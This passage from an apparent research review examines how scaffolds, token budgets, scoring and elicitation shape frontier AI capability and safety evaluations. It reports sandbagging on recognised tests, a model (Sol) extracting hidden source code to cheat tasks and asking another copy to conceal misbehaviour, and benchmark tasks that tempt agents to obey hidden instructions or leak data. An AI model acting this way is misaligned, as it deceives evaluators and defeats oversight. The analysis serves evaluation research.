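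The mixed-effects model confirms that scaffolds affected the models differently. With five models and three scaffolds there are eight interaction terms, and if all eight were really zero, the test statistic would exceed 15.5 only one time in 20. It was 122 without the interrupted runs, and 83 when Starace counted them as failures. For Opus, moving from ReAct to planner-then-executor added 1.29 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 78 percent. For Haiku the interaction term was −2.13, so the same move changed the log-odds by 1.29 − 2.13 = −0.84, which would lower a 50 percent chance to 30 percent.

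These test statistics are probably somewhat too high. Starace's equation accounts for some questions being harder than others, but not for a question suiting one scaffold better than another, so it treats three attempts at the same question in the same scaffold as more independent than they are. The confidence intervals for the gaps avoid this problem because Starace computed them by resampling whole questions.

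### The 28 points under scrutiny

Of the 348 runs that did not finish, 314 stopped because of the same software fault. For some web pages, Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software could not read. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, and it never occurred in ReAct, which used a different web tool. When Starace counted the interrupted runs as failures, the gap for Opus fell from 28 points to 14.

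Opus had 258 planned attempts at the harder questions in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. It passed 180 and lost 43 to the fault. Its true success rate was therefore between 70 percent, if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 86 percent, if all would have passed, which puts it between 14 and 31 points above ReAct's 56 percent. The figure of 28 assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone as well as the others. That may be optimistic, because Starace traced the error to runs in which the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's working text. Such runs are likely to be long, and long runs may come from hard questions.

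Whether an interrupted run counts as a failure also depends on the estimand. An estimate of how the scaffolds would perform with working software should exclude these runs, but an estimate of how well the systems worked at the time should include them. One could even attribute the interruptions to the scaffold, because Starace patched the client software to read the error code and the agents still stopped when they encountered it.

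The difference in tools is a bigger problem for the 28-point gap. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of how the scaffold organises the work. The two scaffolds with the same tools differed by only 1 point for Opus on the harder questions. The difference in tools could explain most of the 28 points, but so could planning, which both scaffolds other than ReAct do first. Running ReAct with the other scaffolds' tools would have helped to separate the two explanations.

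The mismatch also affects the experiment's most striking result. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Starace rejected the prediction and warned that elicitation may not matter less as models improve. But with the tools held constant, the gaps on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku, under 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the predicted order. Gemini's gap of 11 points fits less well. The experiment is therefore evidence against the prediction when scaffolds and tools vary together. It weakly supports the prediction when only the organisation of the work varies, though mostly because one weak model did badly in one scaffold.

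Two other predictions fared no better than this one. Starace expected the planner-actor-rater scaffold to beat ReAct on the harder questions. It clearly did for the three Anthropic models, by 19 to 28 points, but its leads of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace also expected planning first to help with questions that come with a document. It helped in one of ten comparisons, and that result disappeared once Starace removed the interrupted runs. Only 16 questions had documents, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real effect.

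The gap statistic is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, so it can never be negative, and chance alone makes it positive even when all the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 13. Starace calls it a borderline case because the interval excludes zero, but an interval for this statistic would nearly always exclude zero. The pairwise comparisons are a better guide, and they show no clear difference between any two scaffolds for GPT-5.5.

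### Equal success at unequal cost

Scaffolds can also differ in how many tool calls and how much money they use to reach the same result. On the harder GAIA questions, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 6 for planner-then-executor. Gemini in the planner-then-executor scaffold cost 23 cents per correct answer, while Sonnet in the planner-actor-rater scaffold cost $1.20, partly because interrupted runs cost money without producing answers.

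A smaller experiment on programming tasks found a far wider spread in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and all but the largest of these differences could have been chance. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way, such as idling until time ran out. The pattern was the same with both models, which suggests that it came from the scaffold.

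Eight percentage points is only 4 of the 50 tasks, so the experiment cannot rule out moderate differences in success. The cost result matters for thresholds because two scaffolds that do equally well with plenty of tokens may do very differently when the tester, or an attacker, can afford only a fraction of them.

### Adding components can lower the score

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested whether a model's score with every available aid is an upper bound on what it can do, as a tester might assume. Liu switched five components of a scaffold on and off: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning instructions and a prompt to reflect on each step. Liu ran all 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents and 100 school mathematics problems.

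Tools had the largest effect. On the document questions, Liu scored answers from 0 to 1 by how far their words overlapped with the correct answer. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204, compared with 0.043 for those without. Adding other components to the tools did not help. Over ten repetitions, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.023).

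A different combination worked best on the mathematics problems. Tools, reasoning instructions and reflection together solved 43 percent, against 24 percent for all five components and 22 percent for tools alone. Planning did the most to lower scores on both problem sets, and its Shapley value was negative on each.

Liu concludes that some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set in every setting. Part of this may be luck from picking the best of 31 smaller sets. The ten repetitions address this concern for the document questions. When Liu left out the run that first showed the effect, tools alone still differed from the full set, although less clearly (p = 0.046). The 43 percent figure on mathematics came from a single sweep and was not checked this way.

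The effect was smaller in stronger models. Adding reflection to tools raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama by about 7 points, whereas it had lowered the small model's score by about as much. The best smaller set still scored 0.441, against 0.372 for the full set, but this was one run and the difference could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination Liu tried. Liu also limited every model to four steps of at most 256 tokens, far less than a real agent would get, and extra instructions may do more damage under such a tight limit.

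So there is little evidence that adding components hurts frontier models. But the experiment does show that the fullest scaffold is not always the best, even for a fixed model and task, so a tester looking for the highest achievable score has to try smaller scaffolds too.

Liu's data also illustrate how a good statistical fit can hide an interaction. An equation with one fixed effect for each component and no interactions accounts for 92 percent of the variance among the 32 average scores on the document questions. Adding all ten pairwise interactions made the equation worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. Liu infers that practitioners can assess each component by itself. But much of that 92 percent must come from the large difference between having tools and not having them, so the equation could fit almost as well even if its estimates for the smaller choices were wrong.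 With only 32 averages, Liu also had little chance of estimating ten interactions accurately.

### Success and unsafe actions

A scaffold that helps an agent complete more work may also lead it to do more damage. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 44 tasks in imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. Twenty tasks measure whether the agent gets the work done. The other 24 are designed to elicit harmful actions, such as sending confidential data to an outsider or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. An agent that does nothing scores zero on these, and one that takes a harmful action can score as low as −1.

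The experiment varied two parts of the scaffold separately. One was a set of "skills", files that explain how to operate each service. The other was a general prompt with ten rules, five about safety and five about doing the job thoroughly. Without the skills files, agents made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands. A low score in that condition is weak evidence of how well a model can manage a calendar once it knows the commands.

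With both parts switched on, success rates ranged from 39 to 64 percent and rates of unsafe action from 7 to 33 percent. All six models ran in one common scaffold, OpenClaw, where the top five had success rates of 53 to 63 percent. Their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7 to 23 percent, and the models ranked differently on safety than on success. A capability score would therefore have been a poor guide to which of these five would do the most damage by accident.

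Li and colleagues tested 11 model-scaffold pairings but ran all four combinations of skills and prompt for only five. To save money, they ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only with both off and both on. Those runs can show the combined effect of skills and prompt on these two models, but not the effect of each or whether they interact. The scaffold comparison is also incomplete. Claude Code, for instance, ran with Claude models and one from Zhipu AI but not with Google's or OpenAI's.

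The prompt may also fit the test too closely. Li and colleagues wrote its ten rules after studying 1,200 pilot runs of one of Google's smaller models on 40 tasks. Rules written to prevent failures on a set of tasks tend to help most on those tasks, so the benefit in a real office could be smaller.

### The scaffold that changed the question

Safety benchmarks usually test a model without a scaffold. To test whether the results still hold when a model has one, *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared direct questioning with three scaffolds, using six models and 2,617 questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 resulting records. Most of the excluded records were 2,000 sycophancy answers labelled as coming from one Gemini model but produced by another. This mistake is easy to make, and it would have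 attributed one model's behaviour to another.

Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average. ReAct and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 points. The study tested whether the effects fell within a 2-point margin set in advance, and both did. This is stronger evidence that the average effects are negligible than failing to find a difference would be.

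The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them, and combines their answers. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting usually dropped the answer options. Each copy would then treat its part as an open question, and the final step had to turn the result back into one of the options.

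A separate experiment varied the answer format and the scaffold together, using a different scaffold that showed the whole question to three workers. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers passed whether or not the scaffold was present. With open questions, 837 passed with it and 843 without it. The format itself mattered much more. Open questions raised the score by about 5 points on bias and 20 on sycophancy, and lowered it by 9 on a test of general knowledge. (A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these differences include the change of scorer.)

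Map-reduce thus appears to affect scores by changing the answer format. However, the evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the second experiment used a different scaffold. It is also puzzling that open questions raised the bias and sycophancy scores while map-reduce lowered the overall score. The score may drop when the final step converts free-form answers back into options.

### How a small share of variance can hide a large gap

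*Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 15.1 percent to the choice of benchmark. The scaffold's small overall share is compatible with large effects on individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 less safe by 16.8 points and Llama 4 safer by 18.8, a difference of 35.6 points.

The scaffold's share of the variance is small partly because the variance is measured across single answers, each either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation between them has nothing to do with the scaffold. Opus 4.7 scores 55.8 percent on GAIA in ReAct and 83.7 percent in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of about 28 points. In an equal mixture of runs from the two, the scaffold would still account for only about 9 percent of the variance in single outcomes. The three average effects in the safety study are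 much smaller. If the overall rate of safe answers were 75 percent, they would account for just under half a percent.

Opposite effects also cancel, because a scaffold's share reflects its average effect over all models. If a scaffold harms one model as much as it helps another, it gets no share, and the variance counts as interaction between model and scaffold. On GAIA's harder questions, the two scaffolds with the same tools had opposite effects on Haiku and Gemini. Haiku scored 26 points higher in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini scored 11 points higher in the other. In the ten average scores for these two scaffolds, the model accounts for 87 percent of the variance, the interaction for 12 percent and the scaffold for less than 1 percent. Someone who read only the scaffold's share might choose a scaffold for Haiku at random and risk halving its score.

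The shares depend on which models are in the experiment, too. Across all 15 averages in the GAIA table, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the model, an eighth from the scaffold and an eighth from the interaction. Without Haiku, the weakest model, the model's share falls to 24 percent and the scaffold's rises to 54, with 22 percent for the interaction. The results for the other four models are exactly the same in both calculations. Including one weak model is enough to make scaffolds look unimportant, and a set of nearly equal frontier models makes them look decisive. (The tool mismatch inflates the scaffold's share in both.)

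A variance share therefore applies only to the collection of models, scaffolds and tasks it was calculated from. To find out how much of a new model's score comes from its scaffold, a developer has to run that model in several scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues turn the same variances into advice about how to spend a testing budget. Suppose σ<sub>M</sub>² is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, σ<sub>MA</sub>² is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and the tester uses n scaffolds. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot exceed

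σ<sub>M</sub>² / (σ<sub>M</sub>² + σ<sub>MA</sub>²/n)

If the interaction variance is half the model variance, this limit on reliability is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.89 with four. Adding tasks cannot raise the limit, because every new task repeats the same pairing of models with scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, since they come from a leaderboard with two or three scaffolds per benchmark and many missing combinations.

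The formula leaves out the scaffold's average effect, because a scaffold that raises every model's log-odds by the same amount does not change the models' ranking. But whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on its absolute score, so there the average effect counts in full. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. In the GAIA table, the five models average 57 percent with ReAct and 72 percent with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, so their average would fall below a 60 percent threshold with the first and above it with the second.

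## How elicitation effort and scoring change the result

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 3 in 10 runs with a larger budget. A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the tester knows how much effort went into the test and has reason to think that more would have made little difference.

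### Success plotted against tokens

To see what more effort would change, a tester can give each model a very large budget, note how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and plot the success rate at every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and had it summarise its earlier work when its working text grew too long. The gains are averages over the six models:

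| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
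| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25 percent. But on HealthBench, a budget 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

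Scoring affects these curves too. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct, which raised the benefit of resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam from 9 points to 25. Whether a tester should give such feedback depends on the threat. An attacker who runs an exploit can see whether it worked, but a novice who asks for laboratory advice may be unable to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. When the researchers scored the attempts without feedback on only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

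AISI's cyber tests show that the token budget can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI estimates each model's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human would take) at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Assuming a straight line between those points on log-log axes, the horizon would be about 5 hours at 10 million tokens and would reach 8 hours at about 21 million. A developer required to act at an 8-hour horizon would therefore have to act if it tested with 50 million tokens per task, but not if it tested with 2.5 million.

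AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time because, it explained, models without the limit succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The limit is the same for every model, but it restricts newer ones more because they make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The improvement credited to a new model therefore depends on the token budget used to compare it with the old one.

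A better model still improves results more than a larger token budget does. With 10 million tokens on AISI's network attack, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, nearly six times as many. When AISI compared seven models on this attack and a shorter one against an industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by at most 59 percent.

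### Deciding when to stop

If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

Here B is the largest budget and y(B) is the success rate at that budget, in percent. Since log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.3, a curve is flat if the second half of the budget adds less than 0.3 points.

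A single attempt can change whether a curve counts as flat. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a curve with one late success counts as flat and a curve with two counts as rising. The 12 FrontierMath problems gave only 60 attempts per curve, so one late success adds 1.7 points, and a curve counts as flat only if it has none. Even if all 60 attempts were independent, the true rate of late success could still be almost 5 percent. McFadyen and colleagues offer the rule only to describe their curves, and a developer would need many more attempts to use it as proof that a model had reached its limit.

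By this rule, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score. Mythos Preview, in a later version than the one with 3 takeovers in 10, had levelled off at a high score. Sonnet may have lacked a skill that the next step required, but a flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help in that scaffold. A better scaffold might have got Sonnet past that step.

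Evaluators could also stop raising the token budget where the cost per success is lowest. The security firm Irregular proposes this measure, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high for small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, shows curves of this shape for difficult challenges. The lowest point is a good guess at what a thrifty attacker would spend. Stopping there is too early if the threshold concerns what a model can do at all, because a government might be willing to pay ten times as much.

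Attempts can be cheap enough for low success rates to matter. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts costs about $200 per success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or 64 percent for 20 attempts at a 5 percent success rate. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may fail every time for the same reason and a failed attack may alert the defenders.

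Engineers' work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning is harder to count than tokens and attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a rule for when to stop this work in a 2024 example protocol. Engineers improve the agent on a set of development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks so that they can't tune it to the test. They have done enough when another team could not "rapidly and predictably improve" the test results. The protocol also asks for a token budget of at least twice what a human would cost for the same task, and for a higher score if better elicitation is likely later.

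Under METR's rule, evaluators predict what other engineers would achieve, but they have little data to go on. Starace cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62 percent with high elicitation. Two results are too few to show how scores vary with elicitation effort, or whether more effort would have raised the score further.

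### Older models and weaker elicitation in published research

Readers of published research often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to elicit a model's capabilities, or even when they ran the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the best model in each paper was behind the best one available at the time of the test. The research group Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks, and GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a new generation of a model adds about 12 points.

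The audit's results section gives a median lag of 10.45 points, calculated from 12,668 papers. Starace reports 10.85 points across 4,766 papers, and both numbers need correcting. The audit's abstract also gives 10.85. The 4,766 are the papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve, and they used these to study what authors report about their methods.

The median of 10.45 also depends on an assumption about test dates. More than four-fifths of the papers with full text don't give a test date, so the audit assumes 180 days before publication. The median rises to 14.84 if the audit assumes no delay and falls to 3.83 if it assumes a year. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median is 3.52. This is the only figure that doesn't depend on the assumption, but those papers may not be typical, because medical papers state a date far more often than coding papers do.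 The lag seems real, but it could be anything from a third of a generation to a whole one.

All of this lag comes from researchers choosing an older model or a weaker sibling of a model that was already out. For 4,014 papers, the audit found a stronger sibling with a release date within 90 days of the tested model's, and the median difference was 12.63 points. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the audit dates those two models exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to its actual release, cuts the median to 8.54 points.

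Weaker elicitation is a separate problem. The audit counts what authors disclosed about elicitation and doesn't measure the effect in points. Of 524 papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21 percent reported whether it was on. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, under 6 percent reported on tool use. Authors who don't mention reasoning may still have switched it on, so these percentages reflect how seldom readers can check the elicitation, not how weak it was.

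Gringras and Salahshoor also give an illustration in which a software benchmark score falls from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent after nine downgrades. This can't isolate the effect of elicitation either, because each of the three downgrades with measured effects also swaps in an older model, and the effects of the other six are estimated from related experiments. The comparison that Starace cites isolates elicitation better because the model stayed the same.

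### Bounding an attacker and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what people could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Generalization-bounding elicitation establishes an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that testing did not. The two use similar techniques but rest on different assumptions.

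To bound what an attacker could achieve, the developer hires a red team to play the attacker. The bound holds if the team has at least as much skill and labour as the attackers it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try the same task and would probably be more skilled. The same team would be a poor stand-in for a state, or for everyone who might work on a model after its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model).

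The bound can also become outdated as scaffolds and training methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test with newer methods and respond to the results. If the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

One developer says in its safety framework that the resources for elicitation should match those of the attackers it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 75 percent on this criterion, deducting points partly because the framework doesn't state what resources the developer assumes attackers have. Without that information, an outsider can't judge whether the red team was strong enough.

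Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder, since the model may be holding back. The developer can fine-tune it on tasks related to the dangerous one and then test it on tasks it has not seen. For the result to be an upper limit, three things have to be true:

- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks. This may fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. A model that holds back only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems will show nothing unusual in training if that task is among the other five.
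- The training gives a worse score for holding back. It may not if the model learns from human demonstrations and its own best strategy is one that no human would use, or if human graders can't tell a weak answer from the best the model could give.
- The training then changes the behaviour. A model that never tries a strategy gets no reward for it, so training by reward may never bring the ability out.

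Researchers can test the elicitation method on a model they have deliberately built to underperform, checking whether it recovers an ability they know the model has. Redwood Research considers this kind of test the best assurance available. But a model that learned to underperform during ordinary training might do so by a different mechanism. The test also can't show whether elicitation would recover an ability that nobody has ever observed.

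A developer usually needs both bounds. Even a very capable red team may underestimate a model that performs badly whenever it detects red-teaming. A model that performs as well as it can in every test may still have abilities that only a well-funded attacker could bring out.

### Refusal, underperformance and recognising a test

Refusals can hide an ability completely, as they did in Anthropic's safeguards test. They distort the measurement only if the tester is measuring the model's underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer can obtain. They are also easy to see in the transcript.

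Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to see. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily sandbag, so the size of the error depends on two quantities. Suppose a model would succeed in a fraction H of attempts in real use, recognises a fraction a of its test attempts as tests, and succeeds in only a fraction L of those. If it performs as it would in real use the rest of the time, the measured success rate is

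(1 − a)H + aL = H − a(H − L)

Suppose a model succeeds on 60 percent of tasks at full effort (H) and 20 percent at reduced effort (L), and it reduces its effort only on the 30 percent of test tasks that it recognises as tests (a). Its measured score is then 48 percent, so it appears to be below a 50 percent threshold that it exceeds at full effort. If the model tries equally hard whether or not it recognises a test, then L = H and the error is zero, even if it recognises every test.

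Current evidence bears on a more than on L. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about the evaluation and show considerable awareness of its situation. METR did not say how often this happened, and it did not report that the model did worse when it suspected a test. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These are reasons to take sandbagging seriously, but they don't justify adding a particular number of points to a score.

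They do weaken one argument against worrying about sandbagging. Redwood Research wrote, well before METR's evaluation of Sol, that models were probably not capable enough to sandbag selectively. It also suggested looking for breaks in trends, since a model that sandbags might fall suspiciously below the trend from earlier models. That check often gives false alarms on single tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set, so a drop on one dangerous task would not be unusual. A drop across a group of dangerous tasks, with none elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence of sandbagging.

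METR finds the misconduct it saw in Sol somewhat reassuring, because the model was fairly open about it and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### One model with three time horizons

Cheating usually raises a model's score, while refusal and sandbagging lower it. METR gives models software tasks of varying length and estimates the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

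METR normally scores such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or accepted them as successes. The last three columns compare each estimate with invented thresholds of a working day, a working week and four working weeks:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | 8 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
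| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the upper end of the statistical interval under the usual rule is only 8 times the lower end. That interval starts below 8 hours, so the estimate does not clearly cross even the one-day threshold. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to give an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

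A horizon can move this far because it is the point where a fitted curve crosses 50 percent, and the curve may be shallow there. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 each time the task length doubles. A model that succeeds on 40 percent of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 9 hours, and one that succeeds on 60 percent has a horizon of about 28 hours. Rescoring a fifth of the attempts from failure to success therefore roughly triples the horizon. METR has few long tasks, so a handful of disputed attempts can change the horizon substantially.

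The problem resembles the one with Opus's interrupted runs on GAIA. Nobody knows how the attempts would have gone if the model had not cheated. Scoring them all as failures assumes it could have solved none of those tasks honestly, and scoring them all as successes assumes it could have solved every one. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on them as on comparable tasks where it didn't cheat, which is probably too generous if it cheats mostly when stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Even 11.3 hours is not a strict lower bound, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

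For a threshold about automating research, 11.3 hours seems the most sensible of the three figures, because finding the answer to a test doesn't help with a problem nobody has solved yet. For a cybersecurity threshold, some of the same behaviour is evidence of the dangerous skill, since getting hold of hidden source code is part of what attackers do. Using 270 hours there would still be wrong, because that figure counts long software projects as completed when the model had instead broken into the test. A separate score for the break-ins would be more useful.

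METR adds that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. Telling the model more clearly what is off limits might reduce cheating and narrow the range of estimates.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

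## Randomised trials of people with and without AI

Thresholds for biological weapons are mostly about uplift, but tests of agent systems don't include a human user. To measure uplift, researchers give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare the results.

A randomised trial assigns people by lot to work with or without AI, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If people chose for themselves, those who chose AI might be more skilled or more determined than those who didn't, which would distort the comparison. The groups in any single trial will still differ somewhat by chance, and the trial's confidence intervals allow for this.

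Besides assigning participants at random, researchers have to decide what the control group may use, how closely the tasks should resemble the real threat, and whether the AI may change during the trial. These choices can change the result as much as the choice of model does.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

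The control group of 76 people could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Two further tasks tested handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

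Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. These are the results by task (most of the percentages follow from the differences and ratios in the paper):

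| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

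The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025). That result looks stronger, but having AI may have influenced who kept attending, so despite random assignment, the two groups who stayed may differ in more than their access to AI. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one low p-value less surprising.

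Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

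The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, and five tasks provide only weak evidence about a typical task. The upper limit is still useful for setting a threshold, since it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to triple novices' success. It can't be used alone to estimate how many attacks would follow, which also depends on how many people try.

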